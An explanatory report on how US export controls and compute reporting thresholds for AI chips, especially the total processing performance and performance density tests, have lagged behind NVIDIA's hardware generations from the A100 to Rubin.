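# How Rules on AI Chips and Computing Power Fall Behind the Hardware

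## What the rules regulate and how fast the hardware changes

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic behind machine learning at many trillions of operations per second. Companies that develop advanced AI buy or rent these chips by the tens of thousands. Governments can control them more easily than software, which can be copied freely, because only a few firms design AI chips and each one is a physical object with a buyer and a published data sheet. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export the most powerful chips to China, and in November 2023 it extended the requirement to a number of other countries. Since November 2026 it has also required licenses for chips bound for data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power, or compute, to Chinese companies. The European Union and California attach duties to AI models trained with more than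 a set amount of computation.

Each of these rules uses a number or definition that officials set on a particular date, and the hardware has kept changing since. How much that matters depends on what the rule counts.

### What an AI chip does

Running a neural network mainly means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, called matrices. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that engineers first developed for video games but that also suit this work. The American company NVIDIA leads the market. Its GPUs contain special circuits called tensor cores. According to NVIDIA's technical description of its Blackwell Ultra chip, a tensor core multiplies small matrices in a single instruction, while older circuits processed them one element at a time.

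Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and one petaFLOP/s is a million billion FLOP/s. NVIDIA's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom after 2022, has a peak speed of 0.99 petaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Peak speed is the rate the circuits could reach if data always arrived on time, and real workloads reach a fraction of it.

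A chip's speed depends partly on the number format, which fixes how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, a 4-bit number only 16. Longer formats are more precise but take more storage and compute, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones, as Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, notes in its database. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed. To compensate for having only 16 values, NVIDIA's 4-bit format stores a common scale factor for every block of 16 numbers and another for the whole matrix, which stretch or shrink the available values to fit. NVIDIA claims that accuracy often stays within about one percent of the 8-bit result, but its figure is for running models, not training them.

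Data sheets can mislead because manufacturers often quote "sparse" rates, which assume that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. NVIDIA advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for its newest GPU, Rubin, which is a sparse figure at 4 bits. The dense figure, with no skipping, is 35 petaFLOP/s.

Fast arithmetic is of little use if data reaches the processor too slowly. Leading AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between the two each second. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, the chip has to read the whole model from memory, and at 3.35 terabytes per second it can do that about 48 times a second. Its arithmetic circuits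 are fast enough to produce roughly 14,000 tokens a second. Operators narrow this gap by answering many users at once, so that one pass through memory serves them all, but for a single user, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Storing a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes 13 H100s, and the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so they need fast links. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between neighboring GPUs, moves 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. In the company's current product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, such links join 72 GPUs in one cabinet, or rack, so that they work as a single machine. Traffic between racks goes over an ordinary data-center network, at about a seventh of the speed per GPU.

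People use this hardware for training and inference. Training produces a model, and its usual measure is the total number of FLOP in the run. This total depends on time as much as on speed. A cluster with a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s that runs for 100 days at 40 percent of peak performs about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster half that size reaches the same total in 200 days. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Each request takes far less compute than a training run, but requests continue for as long as the model is in use. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, cites an expectation that inference will account for up to two-thirds of all AI compute this year.

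### How export controls and reporting thresholds work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. On its control list, advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090 and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Listing an item does not ban its export, but the exporter may need a license, depending on the combination of item and destination, and sometimes on who will use the item and for what.

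If a license is required, the outcome depends largely on the policy officials use to review the application. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for most of the destinations covered and a presumption of denial for Macau and Country Group D:5. A presumption of denial means refusal unless there is a strong reason to approve. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Case-by-case review falls between the two presumptions, and officials weigh each application without a default answer. A subsidiary in a third country loses the presumption of approval if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

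The American controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain items that foreign factories make with American technology. If the controls covered only exports from the United States, they would miss nearly all the leading American AI chips, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. By IFP's count, TSMC has almost 90 percent of the world's leading-edge production capacity.

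BIS has issued its main chip controls as interim final rules. A US agency usually publishes a draft, collects comments and then adopts the rule, but an interim final rule takes legal effect before comments are collected. In 2023 BIS defended this approach by arguing that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. However, mistakes in the rule also take effect before the public can comment on them. The first rule, of October 2022, drew 43 comments on 78 topics. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but did simplify the chip calculation. BIS can impose a numerical limit within days, but it has been much slower to revise one. Its corrections to the first rule took effect thirteen months after the original.

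A reporting threshold is much milder than an export limit. A company that crosses it may carry on but must give the authorities or the public some information. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a developer must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If a reporting threshold is too low for current hardware, it produces paperwork, whereas an export limit that is too low stops sales of ordinary chips or delays them until a license is granted. If a reporting threshold is too high, a regulator can lower it and ask for the reports it missed, but lowering an export limit doesn't bring back chips that have already gone abroad, where they keep working for years.

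### Chip generations from the A100 to Rubin

IT-Online reported that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, spoke of an "annual cadence" of new generations at the unveiling of Rubin in January 2026. The table shows each GPU's peak dense rates in petaFLOP/s and excludes integer formats.

| Chip | Date | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
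| A100 | May 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | 40 GB, later 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s, later 2.0 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s |
| H100 | September 2022 | 0.99 | 2 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| H200 | November 2024 | 0.99 | 2 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Blackwell | March 2024 (announced) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | August 2026 (first production shipments) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

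The dates and 16-bit rates for chips before Rubin come from Epoch AI, with the GB200 version representing Blackwell. The other figures come from NVIDIA, and those for Rubin are from its current product page.

Rubin is four times as fast as the H100, a chip four years older, in 16-bit operations and almost nine times as fast in 8-bit operations. When each chip uses the shortest format it supports, Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. All three figures are correct, and a regulator has to choose among them before setting a threshold. The US measure for controlled chips, total processing performance, multiplies the rate of operations by their bit length to even out the formats. Over the same period, memory bandwidth grew almost sixfold and link speed a little more than threefold.

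Progress has also been uneven. Two of the five steps in the table left the 16-bit and 8-bit rates unchanged. The H200 is an H100 with 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth, and Blackwell Ultra increased memory and 4-bit speed by 50 percent each.

Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance across the whole market has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's top chips has grown faster, rising thirteenfold from the A100 to Rubin in a little over six years, or about 50 percent a year. Memory used to lag, with capacity and bandwidth doubling only every four years according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). From the H100 to Rubin, however, bandwidth doubled about every year and a half. The NVIDIA figures cover one company's flagship chips and are not a market average, but the American rules are mostly about those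 chips.

Some of the growth comes from putting more silicon into what the industry still calls one chip. According to conference slides by NVIDIA (2024), the A100 and the H100 are each a single piece of silicon of a little over 800 square millimeters, close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. Blackwell joins two such pieces, for a total of more than 1,600 square millimeters. The transistor count rose from 54 billion on the A100 to 80 billion on the H100 and 208 billion on Blackwell. Wccftech gives 336 billion for Rubin.

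Rubin also shows how much notice regulators can get of a new generation. NVIDIA presented it at the CES trade show in January 2026, with the chips due in the second half of the year, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026). Customers received samples in February, and on May 31 NVIDIA (2026) announced that production was ramping up. Production shipments began in early August, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. That was seven months after the specifications became public, though they were not quite final. Wccftech's launch report lists NVLink's speed as 3.6 terabytes per second, while NVIDIA's page now lists 3.

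NVIDIA (2026) named five cloud companies that had Rubin racks running by August 26. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the platform earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which NVIDIA called the fastest ramp in its history. On December 1, an NVIDIA executive said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, converted to about 72,000 GPUs a month.

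### Growth of the largest clusters

Developers train leading models on many chips at once, so the size of the largest clusters matters as much as the speed of their parts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best public data, covering 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It measures performance by adding up the peak dense rates of all the chips at each site. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power demand by a factor of 2.0.

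In January 2019, the largest known AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 GPUs. In March 2025, it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 GPUs and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and the system drew 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so they may have missed a larger system. They project that if the trends hold, the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, though they doubt that so much power will be available.

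Pilz and colleagues counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it had at least one percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They avoided a fixed threshold in FLOP/s because they expected hardware improvements to make it useless within their six-year window.

A given number of chips, or of megawatts, provides much more compute in late 2026 than it did in early 2025. In March 2025, Colossus had a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The 72,000 Rubin GPUs that NVIDIA now ships in a month add up to 2.9 × 10²⁰. NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 80 percent of Colossus's peak with a fifth of the chips and a third of the power. These are peak rates from a manufacturer's plan, not measurements at a working site, but the direction is clear.

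If the trend Pilz and colleagues found has continued, the leading system at the end of 2026 should have about 10²¹ FLOP/s, five times as much as Colossus had in March 2025. That would take a million H100s but only 250,000 Rubins, which is three and a half months of shipments at the current rate.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 according to IFP. Clusters grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and longer runs account for part of the difference.

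### The American chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The entries below are the main American rules and decisions on AI chips over the same years. Those for 2022 and 2023 are based on BIS's own text, those for December 2025 and January 2026 on IFP, and the rest on *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

- October 7, 2022: BIS releases the first controls on advanced AI chips, on computers that contain them and on certain chipmaking equipment.
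- November 17, 2023: A revised chip rule takes effect, with new technical parameters and more countries.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips and some model weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will permit sales of the H200 to China.
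- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X.
- November 19, 2026: An interim final rule takes effect that covers data centers renting compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Between the first date and the last, NVIDIA brought out the H200, Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin.

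These controls and the reporting laws try to govern three things: chips, computation, and access. A chip crosses a border once, and anyone can look up its properties. Computation is the total number of operations that went into a model, and usually only the developer who ran the training has the full record. Access doesn't require a chip to cross a border, because a company can rent chips in a foreign data center and use them over a network from its own offices.

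## Processing power as the measure of a controlled chip

BIS decides which chips need a license using total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can usually calculate from a manufacturer's data sheet. It also uses performance density to catch chips that fall below the TPP threshold but are fast for their size.

### How to calculate the two numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), and multiplying matrices consists mostly of repeating this step. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per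 second, times the bit length.

The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, 1,979 trillion, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is again 15,832.

The rule specifies details of the TPP calculation that engineers might otherwise interpret differently. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, even if the chip adds up the products in a longer format. The speed is the theoretical peak, and BIS takes the highest figure the manufacturer claims. For chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts. If different formats give different results, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

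The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A chip also reaches the threshold with 75 trillion at 64 bits, a format used for scientific simulations, even if it is slow in every other format.

Performance density is TPP divided by what the rule calls the applicable die area, in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable area is the sum of the full area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. Chipmakers use them in all their advanced processes. Memory dies and logic dies with the older flat transistors don't count. The H100 has one logic die of a little over 800 square millimeters, so its performance density is just under 20.

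### The 2022 test, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first test, which required a license for China only if a chip met two conditions. Its speed times its bit length had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The transfer rate covered both directions and all connections except those to ordinary working memory. The combination suited a rule partly about supercomputers, which depend on fast links.

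The A100 met both conditions narrowly. Its NVLink connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its speed times bit length comes to about 5,000. The H100 was well above both thresholds. But a chip that did not meet one of the conditions needed no license under this entry, however far it exceeded the other.

NVIDIA used that gap to release the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, GPU designers made their China versions by disabling links and computing cores. For the A800 and H800, slower links were enough. The rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a software limit that customers could remove would not have exempted them. NVIDIA had to cut the H800's link speed to less than two-thirds of the H100's, but it could keep the full 16-bit speed, which was more than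 three times the other condition's limit.

A year later BIS wrote that chips outside the controls could provide nearly the same capability for training AI models as the controlled ones. Manufacturers could avoid the condition BIS had set with little loss of performance for their customers.

The 2022 test was also hard to calculate. It counted almost anything a processor does as an operation, including changes to single bits. Commenters complained that the industry had no agreed definition, and one asked whether the rule applied to parts for routers and switches. BIS replied that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment. The test also defined bit length by the longest input or output, so an 8-bit multiplication with a 32-bit result could count as a 32-bit operation and score four times as high. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation, but after consulting an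 advisory committee, it decided to rewrite the rule around multiply-accumulate computations.

### The lines since October 2023

The revised rule dropped the transfer rate from the test for advanced chips. BIS wrote in one reply to commenters that the new entry keeps this condition, but the entry's legal text doesn't contain it, and Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) also describes it as removed. A transfer rate remains in a separate anti-terrorism entry for much weaker chips.

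In its place came performance density and two levels of control. The table shows what they mean for a data-center chip bound for China.

| Level | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | license |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | license |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice |

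To use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC, an exporter must tell BIS about the planned sale in advance. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review it. If they object, the exporter can't use the exception. Sales for military purposes don't qualify.

BIS has since amended the entry, but an April 2026 change in the Federal Register only moved a deadline for chip designers. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the remote-access rule of November 2026 still takes its list of controlled chips from 3A090. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports to China case by case for some chips that are above these thresholds but have a TPP below 21,000.

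The density threshold of 5.92 makes more sense when compared with the A100. Dividing the TPP threshold of 4,800 by 5.92 gives 811 square millimeters, which is roughly the area of an A100 and close to the largest die that anyone can print in one piece. A chip of that size that just reaches the TPP threshold therefore also just reaches the density threshold. The A100, NVIDIA's flagship of May 2020, has a density of about 6 and is slightly above both thresholds, which haven't changed since 2023.

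BIS introduced performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, but it would still need a license because its density would remain just under 20. If the design were cut into ten equal chips, they wouldn't need a license, because each would have a TPP of 1,583 and density doesn't count below a TPP of 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect all ten to match one H100.

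A manufacturer can also lower density by using more silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than 3,000 square millimeters, or nearly four full-size dies, to get its density below 1.6 and escape the controls. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs only 750 square millimeters, because the density threshold at that level is 3.2. A manufacturer can get there by disabling most of the cores on a full-size die, since the disabled parts still count as area. NVIDIA's H20, a cut-down chip with fast memory, avoids the controls this way.

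The 2023 test is a clear improvement in one respect, because working around it requires a much larger cut in speed than working around the earlier test did. NVIDIA would have to cut an H100's arithmetic speed by about 85 percent to bring it below 2,400, while the H800, which got around the earlier test, kept all of its 16-bit speed.

### How number formats affect TPP

An article in the National Law Review (2026) gives approximate TPPs of 36,000 for NVIDIA's B200 (Blackwell) and 54,000 for its B300 (Blackwell Ultra). The 50 percent increase comes entirely from faster 4-bit arithmetic, since NVIDIA left the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds unchanged.

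The next table breaks the measure down by format, using NVIDIA's dense floating-point rates. The Blackwell figures are about 10% higher than the article's, which appear to be for slower versions of the same chips.

| Chip | From 16-bit speed | From 8-bit speed | From 4-bit speed | TPP (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | – | – | 5,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – | 15,800 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
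| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

Up through the first Blackwell chips, halving the bit length doubled the speed, so an exporter got the same TPP whichever format it used in the calculation. On Blackwell Ultra, going from 8 to 4 bits triples the speed. On Rubin, the speed more than doubles between 16 and 8 bits instead, and the chip's TPP would be just as high without 4-bit arithmetic.

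BIS said in 2023 that it had revised the thresholds to cover chips for AI training. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, but for a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, it offers more memory and no faster arithmetic. Its TPP therefore overstates its advantage in training unless developers move to 4 bits, where they will benefit from the extra speed.

The measure can also understate progress. TPP counts one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations. But if 8 bits are precise enough for a training run, the developer needs about as many operations as with 16 bits and can do them twice as fast. By TPP, an H100 is a little over three times as powerful as an A100, while a developer who switches from 16-bit numbers on the A100 to 8-bit floating-point numbers on the H100 gets more than six times the peak speed.

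The differences between number formats matter for chips near a threshold, but they don't change whether a B200 or a B300 needs a license, as both are far above 4,800. A chip that performs 290 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,640 at that format. If its 4-bit speed were six times its 16-bit speed, as on Blackwell Ultra, its TPP would be 6,960. Its designer could bring it back under 4,800 by removing the additional 4-bit speed, without reducing the 16-bit speed. The formats also matter when BIS adds up the TPP of many chips, as it now does for rented compute.

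BIS could leave 4-bit operations out of the calculation. That would bring TPP closer to how developers train today, but it would let manufacturers sell chips with unlimited 4-bit speed, which are useful for inference. It would also tie the rule to current training methods, which may change. Taking the highest result avoids both problems, but it gives some chips a higher score than their training speed justifies.

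### General-purpose processors

A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software in a computer or server. BIS's list of examples for 3A090 includes GPUs and many other kinds of processor but leaves out CPUs, although a separate anti-terrorism entry mentions them. CSET concludes that BIS either didn't mean to control CPUs as AI chips or thought they would take years to become fast enough. The list is only illustrative, however, so a CPU that crosses the thresholds needs a license, as any other chip would.

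CSET used data sheets and news articles to review more than 900 AI chip products and found that some CPUs had already crossed the control thresholds. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy CPU may require a full license for China, as may Tesla's D1, which CSET also classes as a CPU. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs appear to qualify for the NAC exception. CSET discusses Xeons only up to the fifth generation, and it expected the share of controlled CPUs to rise.

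CPU designers have begun to add circuits for multiplying matrices. In a typical AI server, the CPU sends this work to specialized chips, but moving the data takes time, and using separate chips makes the software harder to write. For some inference tasks, it is easier to run everything on the CPU. Alibaba Cloud advertises Xeon CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver is replacing NVIDIA GPUs with them for certain applications. CSET knew of no significant use of CPUs for training.

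Manufacturers rarely publish a CPU's speed in operations per second, so exporters have to calculate it by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a CPU has 64 cores running at 3 gigahertz, and each performs 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. The CPU then performs 393 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 3,146. If it has 800 square millimeters of logic, its performance density is 3.9, and anyone exporting it to China has to notify BIS.

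But 3 gigahertz might be a boost speed that the CPU reaches only under good conditions, with a base speed of 2 gigahertz. At the base speed, the same CPU has a TPP of 2,097 and a density of 2.6, and it falls outside 3A090. TPP is based on the theoretical maximum, which suggests using the boost speed, but CSET considers the choice a judgment that BIS hasn't settled and recommends official guidance. In its own calculations, CSET uses the all-core boost speed where the manufacturer gives one.

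Whether BIS should exempt CPUs is a harder question. If it does, Chinese companies could use imported CPUs for inference and free their scarce AI chips for training. If BIS keeps the controls, CSET expects American designers to sell versions for China with the matrix circuits disabled, and some Chinese customers to switch to domestic CPUs for fear of losing their supply. Intel could lose substantial revenue, since 27 percent of its 2023 total came from China.

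Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, who wrote CSET's analysis, also advise a law firm on chip policy. They don't say which way BIS should decide.

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards use much the same circuits as AI chips, so each generation gets closer to the control thresholds. BIS exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. It said it wanted to keep the new thresholds from covering more and more of these chips over time.

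For chips with a TPP below 4,800, the intended market can therefore determine whether a license is needed. If two cards have the same processor, with a TPP of 4,000 and a performance density of 7, the card for gamers needs no license under 3A090, while the card for servers needs a full license. The cards are almost the same physically, and the maker's intentions are weak evidence of how a buyer will use them.

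A gaming card at 4,800 or above is controlled but, unlike a data-center chip of the same speed, is eligible for the NAC exception. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 reached this threshold. According to CSET, NVIDIA then produced the RTX 4090D by the same methods as its other cut-down chips. The control also covers ordinary computers that contain such a card. One commenter objected that a single controlled chip shouldn't be enough to bring a whole civilian product under the rules. BIS answered that exporters could otherwise get around the controls by building restricted chips into larger machines.

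In 2023, BIS asked the public how to better separate chips for training large AI systems from other chips. The exemption for gaming cards still ends at a fixed TPP, so it becomes less useful as the cards get faster.

### Chips made from several dies

Performance density is easy to calculate for both the H100, which has a single logic die, and Blackwell, which has two large dies. Blackwell's TPP is about 40,000 and its area is a little over 1,600 square millimeters, so its density is just under 25. Each die on its own would have half the TPP, half the area and the same density.

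The result becomes less predictable if the dies do different jobs. A product with a TPP of 4,000 might have 500 square millimeters of computing dies and another 500 of dies for cache and connections. If all the dies have non-planar transistors, the density is 4, and the product is in the lower level of control. If the supporting dies come from an older process with flat transistors, only the computing dies count toward the area. The density is then 8, and an exporter to China needs a license, although the product does the same calculations at the same speed.

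Excluding older dies prevents manufacturers from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon that does nothing. But they can still add dies from a less expensive process that just qualifies as non-planar. In the example, adding 500 square millimeters is enough to move the product from a license to advance notice, which makes this a realistic option. Escaping the controls altogether is expensive because it takes a total of more than 2,500 square millimeters.

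Data sheets often omit die area, so it is also harder to find than speed. CSET couldn't calculate the performance density of some products because it couldn't find their die area.

### The case for a simple measure

TPP has worked better than its weaknesses might suggest. There is no real dispute about whether the most powerful chips exceed the threshold. The National Law Review gives AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,919, which can be compared directly with the H100's 15,832 even though the two companies design their chips differently. A customs officer or a competitor can check a chip's TPP without having the chip.

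The obvious alternatives to TPP are each worse in at least one respect. A benchmark that has the chip train a real model would be closer to what BIS cares about, but the result would depend on the software, and software improvements after export could turn a permitted chip into one that should have needed a license. A limit on 16-bit speed alone would be even simpler than TPP, but a manufacturer could meet it by building a chip that is slow at 16 bits and very fast at 8.

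BIS also wanted a measure for a single chip. Its older measure is for whole computers and combines the performance of many processors. A limit on individual chips applies before anyone knows what kind of system they will go into. BIS also acknowledged in the 2023 rule that control parameters may need to be re-evaluated over time, and said it would keep reviewing them.

A simple formula gives the right result only if the figures put into it are accurate. NVIDIA has good reasons to advertise the speed of the finished GPUs it sells. But a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, has to take the customer's word for what a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that customers trying to evade the controls may give false performance figures. It also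 found that a chip's performance can be hard to assess even from the design file, which some contracts forbid the foundry to analyze.

Packaging also makes the threshold harder to enforce, because a customer can order dies that look harmless on their own and hire a different company to assemble them into a product that exceeds it. BIS had told foundries to investigate any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but by 2025 it had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so a chip with the same ratio would reach a TPP of 4,800 with only about 24 billion transistors. The test works even less well for CPUs, which rarely have high-bandwidth memory.

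BIS concluded that foundries need criteria they can verify themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can check the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip. The 2025 rule therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to get a license for certain advanced logic chips, whatever the chips' destination, unless an approved or authorized company designed them or an approved company packages them. TPP still defines a controlled chip, but a foundry can no longer rely on just any customer's TPP calculation.

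The November 2026 rule further reduces the ways a foundry can treat a chip as uncontrolled. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so a foundry needs a license to deliver their advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer individually.

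## What processing power leaves out: memory and links between chips

TPP measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to move data from its memory and from other chips, and this often limits the speed when people use a finished model. NVIDIA's H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but can generate text faster for a single user.

### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it can use each parameter it reads from memory for many tokens. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must read the parameters again for every token, and it does only about two operations per byte, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decode needs roughly 100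 times as much data per operation as prefill.

The H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Generating text for one user requires only two operations for each byte read, so more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. On Rubin, the ratio rises to about 910 operations per byte.

Memory bandwidth therefore sets the speed limit for a single user. For the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the maximum number of tokens per second is the bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes. The H20's specifications in this table come from Tom's Hardware, and the last three rows are calculated limits, not measurements.

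| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 57 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, 32 requests at once | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| Tokens per second, very many requests at once | 2,110 | 14,140 |

With batching, or answering several requests together, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 requests. The H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 reaches its limit at about 295. With full batches, the H100 is almost seven times as fast.

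However, each conversation also needs its own memory. The chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a KV cache, which other users can't share. Suppose each conversation needs half a gigabyte. With the 70-gigabyte model loaded, a single H100 has room for 20 conversations and an H20 for 52, which limits the H100 to about 840 tokens per second and the H20 to about 2,100. On servers with eight GPUs, the H100s are faster. Each server stores the model only once and has room for more than a thousand conversations, so the H100s can reach about 48,000 tokens per second and the H20s about 17,000. Which chip is better for inference depends on how many users share it and how long they are willing to wait.

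Software can also change how much memory limits a chip's speed after the chip has left the factory. In speculative decoding, which NVIDIA describes as increasingly important, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. One pass through memory can then yield several tokens, so a single user can get more than the 48 or 57 tokens per second in the table.

### The H20 from 2023 to 2026

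NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay under the thresholds that BIS announced in October 2023. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its die is a little over 800 square millimeters, which puts its performance density just under 3. An exporter therefore needed neither a license nor advance notice.

According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, the H20 has 78 active core clusters, compared with 132 on the fastest H100s. That accounts for only part of the 85 percent drop in speed, so each remaining cluster must also do matrix arithmetic at roughly a quarter of the H100's rate. The H20 has the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth as the H100, and customers can combine eight of them in a server. The earlier H800 had full arithmetic speed but slower links, and with both chips NVIDIA reduced only what the rule measured at the time.

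Before mass production began, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the H20 would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* estimates that the H20 produces 20 percent more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, with 25 percent less delay between tokens when few users share the chip. These estimates are close to the H20's 19 percent advantage in memory bandwidth.

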